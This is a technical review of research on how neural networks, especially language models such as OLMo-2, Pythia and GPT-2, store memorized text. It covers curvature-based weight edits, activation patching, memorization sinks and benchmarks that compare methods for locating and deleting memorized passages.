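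The curvature edit and singular-value truncation, which removes a matrix's weak components, did almost equally well on OLMo-2 7B, although they rank directions differently. This weakens the case that curvature in particular identifies memories. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's strongest components may line up with its sharp directions, but they did not test this directly. The curvature edit did better on the 1-billion-weight model, where it reduced exact recall of quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for truncation. It also left fewer near-verbatim quotations in the larger model (23.8% compared with 30.4%).

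The edit also relies on some labels. Computing the covariance matrices requires only ordinary text, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how much curvature to keep. They tried layers throughout the model, alone and in combinations of up to three. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where they work, expresses the hope that statistics of the data could eventually replace this search.

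Comparing raw curvature between layers may not be enough to show which layers store memorized content. *LSVD* (2026), which uses K-FAC to compress models that process images and text, found that its estimates of the loss are useful within a layer but may not be comparable across layers. K-FAC can underestimate the total curvature in one layer and overestimate it in another. Even with accurate estimates, a layer with many flat directions could store many memories or do little.

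### Recovering the true labels of images

Random labels make it easier to see what the edit leaves behind, because each mislabeled image has a correct label that the network can return to. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet, with random labels on 10% of the training images. They edited the feed-forward layers in the first and last of its 12 blocks and kept 75% of the curvature.

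| Model | Gives the memorized label | Gives the true label | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

The first two columns cover the training images with random labels. After the edit, the network classified two-thirds of them correctly, although it had never received their true labels. It must still have been able to recognize what they showed, much as the models in *Reason to Rote* kept traces of the correct sums beneath the memorized ones. Accuracy on new images also rose by 4.7 points. A network trained without random labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the random labels.

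The sharp and flat directions differed more in how strongly they responded to memorized images when the network was trained with stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights. This may be because weight decay pushes a network to use shared directions wherever it can, but the experiment does not establish the reason.

### What else the language model lost

Merullo and colleagues tested the edited OLMo-2 7B on a range of other tasks. Open-book questions come with a text that contains the answer, while closed-book questions require the model to recall it.

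| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit reduced performance only on some tasks. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same reasoning as before to reach 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. On a set of university-level questions, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science. Accuracy at evaluating expressions such as "not True and False" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

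Among facts, accuracy fell most for the rare ones. It dropped by 78% relative to the unedited model for the chief executives of companies, but barely changed for the largest cities of countries. This fits the dilution argument, because fewer training examples depend on a rare fact. The frequency ranking is approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

Memorized text can be suppressed with smaller losses than these. On a test of school mathematics problems, the curvature edit lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 44.7%, while the trained mask lowered it only to 61.0% and suppressed the training passages almost as well. The mask left many more quotations intact, so it may have done less damage simply because it removed less, but the model still lost many of its memorized passages and kept most of its arithmetic.

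### Exact curvature in small networks

Bernstein and colleagues avoided the K-FAC approximation by using networks small enough that they could compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. They trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of pure noise with random labels. They then kept only the k sharpest directions of one layer and measured accuracy for different values of k.

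In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on real photographs, but with those directions the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their memorized labels. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as more directions were included, because by that point the network represents noise images much like real photographs with the same label. A layer's flat directions can therefore hold what is specific to memorized examples only if the network still processes those examples differently at that layer.

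They also traced how many training images contributed to each direction in the first layer. Real photographs dominated the sharp directions and noise images the flat ones, as the dilution argument predicts. But when they instead gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels, correctly and incorrectly labelled images contributed in a constant ratio across the whole spectrum. Keeping only the sharp directions still affected the two groups differently, so dilution cannot fully explain the results for wrong labels. The network probably processes a mislabelled frog using the same general features it uses for other frogs, plus whatever distinguishes that image.

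The result also depended on which data Bernstein and colleagues used to compute the Fisher matrix. When they used only correctly labelled images, the sharp directions in one of the last convolutional layers separated mislabelled images from the rest. The separation was much weaker when they used the full training data. It broke down for all layers together. A direction that looks flat for one dataset can be sharp for another, and using only clean data requires knowing which examples are correctly labelled.

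#### Memorized rules

A third experiment tested whether the same method works when a network memorizes something that never appears in its data. A small transformer received pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, with

y = w · x

for a hidden vector w, and had to predict the output for the last input. In each sequence, w came from a fixed set. Early in training, the transformer learned to work out even unfamiliar vectors from the pairs it was given. With a small set, it later memorized the vectors in the set and became worse at handling new ones.

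Keeping only the sharp directions in the feed-forward layer of the network's second block, out of three, partly reversed this change. Predictions improved for new vectors, closing about half the gap to the network's best earlier performance, and got worse for memorized ones. Doing the same to any other layer made both kinds of prediction worse. In this network, at least, memorization was concentrated in one layer as well as in certain directions.

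#### A model that can be solved exactly

Bernstein and colleagues also built a linear model of the effect. Each training example has r informative features and d random ones. They call the random features a barcode, because they carry no information about the label but differ from one example to the next. Some of the labels are wrong. With limited data, a few barcode features will match the errors by chance, and fitting the model gives them weight. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected error on new examples by

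ΔR = V · d / (n − r − d − 1)

where V is the total variance of the label noise and n is the number of training examples. The formula holds when n − r is greater than d + 1. With 10 informative features, 100 barcode features and 1,000 examples, the reduction is 100/889, or about 11% of V. With 10,000 examples, it is only about 1%, because chance matches become rarer.

This calculation assumes that one can tell the barcode from the informative features, whereas an edit based on curvature has to infer the difference. In a linear model, the curvature along a feature's weight is proportional to the feature's variance. The barcode features have variance 1, and an informative feature stands out only if its variance exceeds

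1 + √(d / (n − r))

which is about 1.32 in the example with 1,000 examples. A real but weaker feature, with a variance of 1.2, gets mixed up with the barcode, so deleting flat directions removes useful information along with the noise. When few labels are wrong, the best choice in this model is to delete nothing. When many are wrong, it is best to delete some of the flat directions and keep the rest.

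### Removing one chosen memory

These edits all remove memorization in bulk. They cannot delete one person's address while keeping a memorized poem, because both would lie in directions that are flat on average. Bernstein and colleagues call this de-memorization to distinguish it from unlearning, which aims to remove specified content.

They tried to remove single memorized examples, using the fact that the loss on such an example rises sharply when the weights move in certain directions. They computed a Fisher matrix from one image at a time and deleted its sharpest directions. This changed the network's labels for memorized images more easily than for ordinary ones, and the network then gave mislabelled images their true class more often than the wrong label it had learned. When the target was a mislabelled image, deleting nine directions left the network's answers unchanged for at least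 99.8% of the other mislabelled images. When the target was a noise image, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, apparently because the noise images shared directions, while accuracy on new photographs fell by less than a percentage point. The method requires a copy of the example to be removed, and these tests cover only a small image classifier.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, use related mathematics to remove content that the user specifies. Let Σ⁺ be the covariance matrix of a layer's inputs for the content to remove and Σ⁻ the one for everything else, both as sums over examples. The part of the weights to subtract is

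W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

where † stands for a generalized inverse. If the target contributes nine-tenths of the input strength along some direction, the formula removes nine-tenths of the weight there, and if it contributes one-tenth, the formula removes one-tenth. Like K-FAC, the method uses the covariance of a layer's inputs, but it ignores the gradients at its output. It requires no training, only a pass over the data.

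The method removed single classes from image classifiers with little effect on the other classes. Kwon and colleagues also tested whether it could make Llama-3.2-1B forget a set of questions and answers about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. The exact memorization score fell from 1 to 0.03, lower than with any of the methods based on further training. However, its privacy score was only 0.65, on a scale where 1 corresponds to a model that had never trained on the material, while the best of those methods reached 0.95.

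This is evidence that a formula can remove targeted content, but not that memories have directions of their own. The method removes the ability to recognize cats, which is general knowledge, in the same way that it removes a set of memorized answers. It finds directions that the target uses more than the comparison data does, and reducing their weight also weakens other content that uses them.

### Memories or rarely used skills

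The drops in performance on arithmetic and rare facts have two possible explanations. The model may partly memorize its arithmetic, for example as a table of common sums, or the flat directions may hold a precise general procedure that ordinary text seldom requires. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and Goodfire's summary describes these directions as containing memorized content "and other rarely-used patterns".

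Two methods show that flat directions can hold new skills and knowledge. In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) computed curvature from 256 samples of web text, then trained models in mathematics and programming while allowing changes only in flat directions. The models learned these skills about as well as with competing methods and kept more of their general knowledge. *CrispEdit* (2026) ranks directions by the same products of eigenvalues as Merullo and colleagues, but writes edits into the flat directions instead of deleting them. Neither result shows where a model stores the arithmetic it learned in its original training. But both suggest that flat directions are simply those that matter little for the chosen sample, since they can hold mathematics and code as well as memorized text.

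*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found a similar pattern in attention heads. Pruning heads that contributed little to general language tasks reduced verbatim recall. Pruning the same number of random heads sometimes reduced recall even more, but it ruined the model. In GPT-2-XL, for instance, perplexity rose from 10 to 147. Heads that the model hardly uses for ordinary text evidently matter for recitation, though other uncommon abilities could depend on them too.

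The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the view, in which verbatim recall depends heavily on directions that most text does not use but shares them with other abilities, such as arithmetic. Repeating the edit on OLMo-2 with curvature computed from text rich in calculations would test how far memorized text and arithmetic can be separated. Directions that serve arithmetic would then have higher measured curvature, so the edit would keep them. If the model could calculate but still not recite, the original loss in arithmetic would be due mostly to the choice of text used to compute curvature. If it regained both abilities, they would share directions that no ranking by curvature could separate.

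## The view that memorized text is rebuilt with general language ability

A language model that recites a passage may produce many of the words just as it produces any other text, and need information specific to the passage only for the rest. Huang and colleagues argue for this view in their study of Pythia. They also conclude that models have no weights or mechanisms just for verbatim recall, and that removing memorized text without damaging the model will therefore be very difficult. Their experiments are good evidence that recall uses general language ability, but weaker evidence that recall cannot be separated from that ability.

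### Two copies of one model

To see how planted passages change a model, Huang and colleagues continued training two copies of Pythia from the same checkpoint (a version saved partway through training). Both copies, a control and a treatment model, saw the same text in the same order, except that the researchers replaced a few of the treatment model's examples at regular intervals, such as one in every 50,000, with passages they wanted it to memorize.

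They collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from news reports, encyclopedia articles, research papers, novels and program code, all published after the cutoff date of Pythia's training data. No passage shared more than 50 consecutive characters with that data. They also made a copy of each passage with its tokens in random order. The planted text made up less than 0.04% of the treatment model's training data, so the two models should otherwise be almost the same.

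The researchers measured memorization by prompting the model with pieces of a passage, 8 to 64 tokens long, and counting how many tokens it continued correctly before its first error. The passage's score was the longest such run. Because they had limited computing power, they trained on shorter texts and in smaller batches than Pythia's developers had, so the number of repetitions a passage needed to be memorized in these experiments doesn't carry over directly to the original training.

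### What makes a passage easy to memorize

Later checkpoints, which predict text better in general, memorized longer stretches than earlier ones after the same number of repetitions. All but one of the checkpoints tested also memorized less of the shuffled passages than of the originals. Shuffled passages are full of unusual token combinations, so they should have been easy to memorize if models recalled text by recognizing such a combination and looking up what came next. Huang and colleagues infer that recall draws on the structure of ordinary language.

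But a separate store could produce much the same pattern if it held only corrections. Suppose an early checkpoint can guess 30 of a passage's 100 tokens, and a later one can guess 50. The early checkpoint must memorize 70 tokens and the later one only 50, so the later one will reproduce more of the passage after the same training, even if all the corrections are in a few dedicated neurons. A shuffled passage would need nearly 100 corrections at either checkpoint. This explanation does not easily account for why later checkpoints also memorized more of the shuffled passages, since no checkpoint can guess random tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that models gradually learn a general way of storing arbitrary strings from material such as web addresses and the digits of π.

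General ability also explains most cases in which a model seems to have memorized a text after one exposure. Among the rare passages that the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia had apparently memorized, 54% followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, 21% were variants of other texts in the data, 17% continued a pattern such as a number series, and 8% combined common phrases. In Huang and colleagues' examples, a checkpoint saved before the passage appeared in training could already produce it, or something very close. When they inserted new passages into the training data once, the model reproduced longer stretches if each training step covered fewer examples. With 128 examples per step, the most they tested, the 6.9-billion-weight model reproduced an average of about 12 tokens of the originals at its peak, and about 5 of the shuffled versions. Pythia's original training used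 1,024 examples per step, so the model could probably reproduce even less after one exposure.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that a model with 1 billion weights needed to see a passage about 64 times before it recited much of it, and that larger models needed fewer exposures. Extrapolating from models of up to 8 billion weights, the paper estimates that a model with 70 billion might need only two or three. The finding about single exposures may therefore not hold for models much larger than Pythia.

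A model can recite text that its training data did not contain word for word. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half each model could produce from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models, which still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. The data still contained near-copies of the completed passages they checked. Boilerplate makes such near-copies common, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that many of the texts the language model OLMo-2-1B completed were software licences and similar notices. When Liu and colleagues deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share of passages completed fell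 to about 1%, and the remaining completions were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

They also fine-tuned a model with half a billion weights on many corrupted copies of a short text, each with about half its tokens replaced at random. The model then reproduced the original, although it had never been trained on an intact copy. Models can evidently assemble a passage from fragments. But the fragments together contained the whole passage, so the model must still have stored that information somewhere in its weights.

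### How much each word depends on the prompt

If a prompt retrieved a whole passage from a store, every recalled token should depend on some internal state that the prompt created. Huang and colleagues tested this with activation patching. Just before the treatment model produced a recalled token, they took one position in the prompt and one layer, and replaced the residual stream there with the stream from an unrelated text. They did this for every position and layer, and scored how much the token at step t depended on the prompt:

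d(t) = 1 − min p(l)

Here p(l) is the share of replacements at location l after which the model still produced the memorized token, and the minimum picks out the most important location. If the token survives only 10% of replacements there, the score is 0.9. If it survives replacement everywhere, the score is 0. (The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but that would contradict its statement that the first recalled token always scores 1.)

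Later tokens in the recitation depended less on the prompt, and some did not depend on it at all. Those tokens often followed from nearby grammar. For example, the object of a verb depended on the verb, and a closing bracket depended on the opening one. Where the prompt did matter, the important states were mostly in the middle layers, which combine information from several tokens. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single state encodes the whole passage, and that the model memorizes some of the tokens and fills in the others.

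The states that trigger recall also don't require the exact original wording. The 6.9-billion-weight model completed the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* even when the prompt moved the Dursleys to Oak Street. Huang and colleagues interpret the triggers as abstract features of the text, and report that similar words preserved recall more often than random ones. But similarity in meaning only roughly predicts recall. The model recited the sentence for "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive", but not for "Mr and Mrs Weasley, of number four, Privet Drive", which is closer to the original.

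*Reason to Rote* found a similar spread of information in transformers that had memorized wrong answers to questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The researchers disabled the attention heads that read Adam's name or one of the relationships. This sharply reduced the model's ability to work out correct answers to new questions, but it harmed recall of the memorized answers less. Each part of the question apparently contributed to the memory, so the model could partly do without one of them. If the model had looked up the answer under an exact key, blocking any part of that key should have made it fail.

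Neither result rules out a dedicated store. A store could work as a chain, with each short run of recalled tokens retrieving the next. The thirtieth token would then depend on the five tokens before it rather than on the prompt, even if the model had memorized all of them. Huang and colleagues also changed only one prompt state at a time, so they could have missed information that several states carried at once, as neurons A and B do in the green-door example.

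The control model helps distinguish a chain from ordinary prediction because it has the same general abilities but was never trained on the passages. It correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the treatment model recalled, so general prediction alone explains about that share of the recitation in this experiment, which included shuffled passages. The rest depended on something the treatment model had learned from the planted text.

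### Moving internal states between the models

Huang and colleagues copied some of the treatment model's internal states into the control model to find out how the treatment model produced the remaining tokens. This makes sense only if both models represent text in nearly the same way, which is plausible because they started from the same checkpoint and were trained on almost the same data. As a check, they copied the state after the last layer, and the control model produced the next memorized token 85% of the time.

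Copying a state from a single location could make the control model produce one or sometimes two memorized tokens, but almost never four. Huang and colleagues see this as further evidence that the information is spread across tokens. But the recitation would probably stop even if the memory were in one place, because the copied state helps with the next token and the control model then has to continue with weights that never learned the passage. For example, the control model would fail in the same way if the treatment model's memory depended on five neurons that had to act again at every new token.

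They also tested whether a layer of the control model could do the work of the corresponding layer in the treatment model. For a feed-forward layer, they compared three ways of copying states:

- In the baseline, the control model receives the treatment model's residual stream, but its feed-forward layer still works on the control model's own input.
- In the input condition, the control model's feed-forward layer also receives the treatment model's input.
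- In the output condition, the control model receives the output of the treatment model's feed-forward layer.

With p for the share of cases in which the control model then produces the next memorized token, the reuse score is

R = (p_input − p_baseline) / (p_output − p_baseline)

Suppose these shares are 20% in the baseline, 50% in the input condition and 70% in the output condition. The treatment model's layer adds 50 percentage points and the control model's layer adds 30, so R is 0.6. The control model's layer produces 60% of the increase that the treatment model's layer does, although its weights were never trained on the passage.

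In the 12-layer model that Huang and colleagues studied, R was above 0.5 for most attention and feed-forward layers. It was only about 0.3 for feed-forward layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, counting from zero. The researchers think these lower layers probably store memorized information, but that it would still be hard to isolate because even there the control model's layers accounted for nearly a third of the effect.

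These scores fit a mixed account at least as well as they fit the view that memorized text has no separate store. If lower layers retrieve the memorized token, the states that reach the upper layers already contain it, and layers with only general training can turn it into output. The test also replaces only one layer at a time. Replacing every layer would produce the control model, which can't recite the passages, so recall must depend on the differences between the two models' weights. Scores above 0.5 in most layers show that few layers are indispensable, but the differences that matter could still be small and specific.

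In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues froze the weights of all attention heads and trained only the feed-forward layers. With a planted passage in every 10,000 examples, the model still memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as when all weights were trained. A model can thus recite new text using attention patterns learned from other text. With one passage in every 50,000 examples, neither training only the feed-forward layers nor training only the attention heads was enough for memorization. The comparison slightly favours feed-forward layers because they have about twice as many weights. It also shows where memories can be stored when some weights are frozen, and ordinary training may store them elsewhere.

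### Natural stories and random strings

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested whether memorized text is hard to remove because it relies on the same parts of the network as general language ability. They compared text that resembles the rest of the training data with text that doesn't.

They trained models with 344 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one version of the data, 100 stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, the 100 repeated stories each had a string of random tokens attached as a canary. Both versions also contained 20,000 stories that appeared once. The researchers then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated texts, and switched those neurons off. One method, pruning, trains a mask that selects neurons to remove. The other, integrated gradients, scores each neuron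 by gradually raising its activation, as Dai and colleagues did for facts.

Both methods harmed the model's prediction of new stories more when they targeted a natural story than when they targeted one with a canary. The difference was largest for integrated gradients, which removed canaries with little damage but was much less effective on natural stories. The losses on repeated and new stories also fell together during training. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the model memorizes natural text with the same parts it uses for language in general, and that experiments with canaries can make removal look easier than it is.

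They measured forgetting by how much the loss on the repeated text rose, which makes this comparison harder to interpret. A model that has forgotten a random string can only guess its tokens, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens its loss would be about ln 50,000, or 10.8 per token. A model that has forgotten a story can still predict much of it because it was trained on other stories, so its loss should rise far less. Natural stories would therefore show less forgetting on this measure even if removal worked equally well on both kinds of text. This doesn't explain the greater damage to new stories, which is the better evidence of shared parts.

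Whether a model recalls a canary also depends on the design of the experiment. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found that models could fail to recall a planted secret even after extensive repetition if training had always supplied it in the input. Recall could become reliable when training required the model to predict the secret from its context. It also depended on the canary's timing and on the other canaries in the data. Results from one way of attaching random strings to stories may therefore not apply to canaries in general.

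### Why training might prefer shared weights

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for sharing. They consider a two-layer linear network, whose output is Wx, where W is the product of the two weight matrices. Each input has general features, which are useful for many examples, and private features. No other example shares the memorized example's private features, so the network could memorize it without affecting anything else.

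Let W\* be the weights with the smallest norm that fit all the other examples, and let Δ be the change in output needed to memorize the last one. If the network uses only the private features, then

‖W‖² = ‖W\*‖² + ‖Δ‖²

If it instead spreads the change over the r independent directions that W\* already uses, plus one new one, then

‖W‖² ≤ ‖W\*‖² + 2‖Δ‖²/r

With r = 10, the shared solution adds at most a fifth as much. An earlier theorem shows that, from certain starting weights, training such a network in infinitely small steps leads to the solution with the smallest norm, so this training cannot end at the fully separate solution.

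A smaller example shows why spreading the change helps. Suppose the memorized input has one general and one private feature, both equal to 1, and the output has to rise by 1. Raising only the private weight, from 0 to 1, adds 1 to the squared norm. Raising both weights by ½ adds ¼ for the private weight and (w + ½)² − w² = w + ¼ for the general weight, where w is the general weight's original value. The total is w + ½, which is less than 1 only if w is below ½, so the theorem has to assume that the weights of the general solution are small.

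The theorem's other assumptions are also restrictive: the network must use the squared loss, its second layer must start at zero, and Δ must be at right angles to every output that W\* can produce. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that a shared solution exists that fits all the data. In the small example, raising the general weight would also change the outputs for other inputs, and nothing guarantees that the network can compensate. The theorem is supposed to apply to natural text, but the proof never uses a definition of "natural", so it does not explain why canaries should be different.

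Even if all the assumptions hold and the fully separate solution is ruled out, training can still end with a solution that is mostly separate. In the small example, suppose the private feature is 3 instead of 1 and both weights start at zero. The smallest weight change that produces the required rise adds 0.1 to the general weight and 0.3 to the private weight. The private feature then contributes 0.9 of the rise, so the memory is almost entirely separate. Under the theorem, training favours some sharing, but the amount depends on the data and the network.

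### Whether shared memories can still be removed

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Huang and colleagues moved states between models with only 160 million weights, although they repeated the prompt test on a model with 6.9 billion. Ghosal and colleagues used an even narrower kind of text. A larger model might reuse more general machinery because it has more available, or it might have more room for private features. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

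A failure to isolate a memory also doesn't prove that it is inseparable from general language ability. Huang and colleagues support their conclusion with stress tests in which reworded or shifted prompts recovered text that existing methods had supposedly removed, but those methods may have chosen the wrong weights. A harmless removal does exist, because subtracting the difference between the treatment and control models' weights from the treatment model would give the control model, which never learned the planted passages and has lost nothing else of note. Finding such a change without a control model is difficult, and it may be even harder for text that appeared early in training, because later learning could have built on it. Ghosal and colleagues trained models that confined much of their memorization to chosen neurons, so natural text does not have to be stored in a heavily shared way.

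Partial separation is possible after ordinary training too. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues suppressed most recitation but worsened arithmetic and recall of facts. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* estimated how much each weight in Pythia had contributed to learning a sample of memorized passages, then set the most influential weights to zero. In the 1-billion-weight model, zeroing 0.002% of the weights was enough to stop exact recall of the sample. The loss on other text changed by less than 0.1, a rise in perplexity of at most about 10%, compared with 20% for the curvature edit on OLMo-2.

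The same study also contains evidence for entanglement. Pythia learned to predict most tokens of the memorized passages early in training, when it also learned basic grammar. This timing is compatible with the successful removal, because memorization and general ability can develop together and still depend on partly different weights. But the researchers tested removal on a sample of only 64 memorized passages and measured only exact recall of 32 tokens, which can overstate how much was removed. They also say the effects on other predictions remain unclear.

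## Do localization methods find the right neurons?

Chang and colleagues compared five localization methods on two benchmarks. The methods found many of the neurons in which researchers had planted a new sentence, and switching off the neurons a method selected made a language model forget much of a chosen passage. But those neurons usually helped the model recall other passages too.

### Planting a sentence and deleting a passage

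The INJ benchmark (for "injection") uses 156 sentences that define things such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. Chang and colleagues plant each sentence in a fresh copy of the model by training only a random 0.1% or 1% of the output vectors vᵢ. Each output vector belongs to one feed-forward neuron, so they know which neurons a method should find. The method names a fixed share of the neurons in every layer, and its score is

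recall = planted neurons named / all planted neurons

GPT-2, the smallest model tested, has 36,864 of these neurons, so 0.1% is about 37. A method that selects 37 neurons, 20 of which are correct, has a recall of 54%, whereas random guessing would average 0.1%.

The DEL benchmark (for "deletion") uses passages that models memorized during their original training, with 505 for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL. GPT2-XL's training data is not public, so Chang and colleagues collected its passages by hand from sources such as poems, software licences and web pages with postal addresses.

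Nobody knows which neurons store these passages, so the test is to switch off the neurons a method selects for one passage and measure accuracy on that passage, accuracy on the other memorized passages, and perplexity on ordinary text. Accuracy is the share of suffix tokens the model predicts correctly when it sees the true text up to each token, so one mistake does not affect later predictions. The bottom layer is left intact because switching off neurons there harms recall of every passage.

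### Five ways to score a neuron

Each method scores every neuron for the target passage and selects the highest-scoring neurons in each layer. Below, L is the model's loss on the suffix. The running times are for one passage in Pythia-6.9B on a single graphics card.

Zero-Out removes each neuron in turn and records how much the loss rises:

score(i) = L(without neuron i) − L

This takes about eight and a half hours, and it misses neurons that can substitute for each other. In the green-door example, A and B would both score zero, because either can produce the 7 without the other.

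Activations measures how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, averaged over the suffix:

score(i) = average of |hᵢ| · ‖vᵢ‖

It takes 0.3 seconds, but it ignores whether the neuron's contribution makes the right token more or less likely.

Integrated gradients is the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. In this version, the activations of all the neurons in a layer rise together from zero to their normal values, instead of one at a time, and each neuron is credited with its share of the change in the probability of the right token. This takes about 43 minutes with 20 steps, and using up to 300 steps did not improve the results.

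Slimming comes from research on shrinking networks. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1. All the values start at 1, and training adjusts them, with the model's weights frozen, to minimize

L + λ Σ mᵢ

The penalty, whose strength is λ, lowers the mask value mᵢ of any neuron the model doesn't need to reproduce the passage. The final mᵢ is the neuron's score. Slimming takes 12 seconds, but many values end up between 0 and 1. A value of 0.4 means the model uses the neuron at 40% strength, whereas the deletion test either keeps a neuron or removes it.

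Hard Concrete avoids this mismatch by pushing the masks towards 0 or 1. At each training step, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for every neuron and computes

s = sigmoid( (log(u / (1 − u)) + log mᵢ) / β )

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply it does so. The method then stretches s to the range −0.1 to 1.1 and sets values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. With mᵢ = 1 and β = 2/3, for example, draws of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 give masks of 0, 0.5 and 1. Training adjusts mᵢ, which makes high masks more or less likely, and the penalty depends on how many masks are likely to be above zero. Training takes about a minute.

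The two mask methods evaluate many neurons at once, so they can detect some backups that Zero-Out misses. A mask for the green door has to keep A or B, so at least one of them gets a high score. But it doesn't have to keep both, and switching off only the one it kept would leave the memory working.

### Results

The table shows each method's recall when it selected 0.1% of the neurons, after Chang and colleagues had planted a sentence in 0.1% of the output vectors. They did not run Zero-Out on Pythia-6.9B because it was too slow.

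| Method | GPT-2 | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| Zero-Out | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 29.3% |
| Activations | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% | 34.0% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when 0.5% of the neurons in each layer were switched off. The number before the slash is the loss on the target passage, and the number after it is the loss on the other memorized passages.

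| Method | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

All five methods do far better than chance, but they select large sets of neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, 0.5% of the neurons is about 2,500, whereas Maini and colleagues removed only about five to change an image's label.

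A fall of 57.7 points may amount to nearly complete forgetting. Pythia-6.9B started at 99.7%, so it still predicted about 42% of the target's tokens, but a model gets many tokens right even in text it has not memorized. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, a smaller Pythia model, early in its training, predicted over 80% of the tokens in passages it would later recite, almost double its share for other passages. The accuracy that remains after Hard Concrete could therefore be mostly ordinary prediction, although some individual passages may have survived without this being visible in the average.

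Chang and colleagues observe that integrated gradients does the least damage to other passages and to perplexity, while the learned masks erase the target best. Integrated gradients does less damage partly because it erases less. When it erases about as much as Hard Concrete, one of the learned masks, neither method is clearly more specific. On Pythia-6.9B, with 0.1% of neurons turned off by Hard Concrete, the target lost 29.2 points and other passages lost 3.8. Integrated gradients had to turn off 0.5% for a similar effect on the target (32.3 points), and other passages lost 4.9. On Pythia-2.8B, the same comparison favours integrated gradients, with other passages losing 2.1 points, against 3.7 with Hard Concrete.

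### Whether the benchmarks agree

Chang and colleagues say that both benchmarks rank the methods in the same order: Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, then Zero-Out and integrated gradients, and Activations last. This holds for the gap between the learned masks and the rest, since Hard Concrete and Slimming both beat the other three methods in every recall test and every test of accuracy on the target.

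The rest of the ranking is less consistent. The activations method had a higher recall than integrated gradients in 9 of the 24 settings, including all six in which the researchers planted a sentence in 0.1% of a Pythia model's vectors. But it always ranked last at lowering accuracy on the target. On Pythia-6.9B, it found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients did but erased less of the naturally memorized text. Slimming had a higher recall than Hard Concrete in 8 of the 24 settings and tied with it in one.

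The planting procedure may explain why Activations does better on planted sentences. Training has to fit a whole sentence into a few output vectors, which may make them unusually long. The Activations score includes vector length, and naturally memorized text does not necessarily produce such long vectors. If this is the reason, high recall on planted sentences partly reflects the method's ability to detect planting.

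### One layer or many

To test whether a single layer holds a memorized passage, Chang and colleagues switched off about 300 neurons in GPT2-XL, either the top six or so from each of 47 layers or all 300 from one layer. Spreading them across layers erased the passage much more effectively. For most layers, switching off even five times as many neurons in that layer alone was still less effective. The exceptions were at the bottom of the network, where switching off neurons also damaged the other memorized passages.

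The conclusion that the memory of a passage is distributed over many layers agrees with the label-noise experiments of Dankers and Titov, but it has the same weakness as other ablation results. Reciting a passage requires ordinary processing in every layer, so removing the most important neurons from all layers disrupts that processing as well as any memory stored there.

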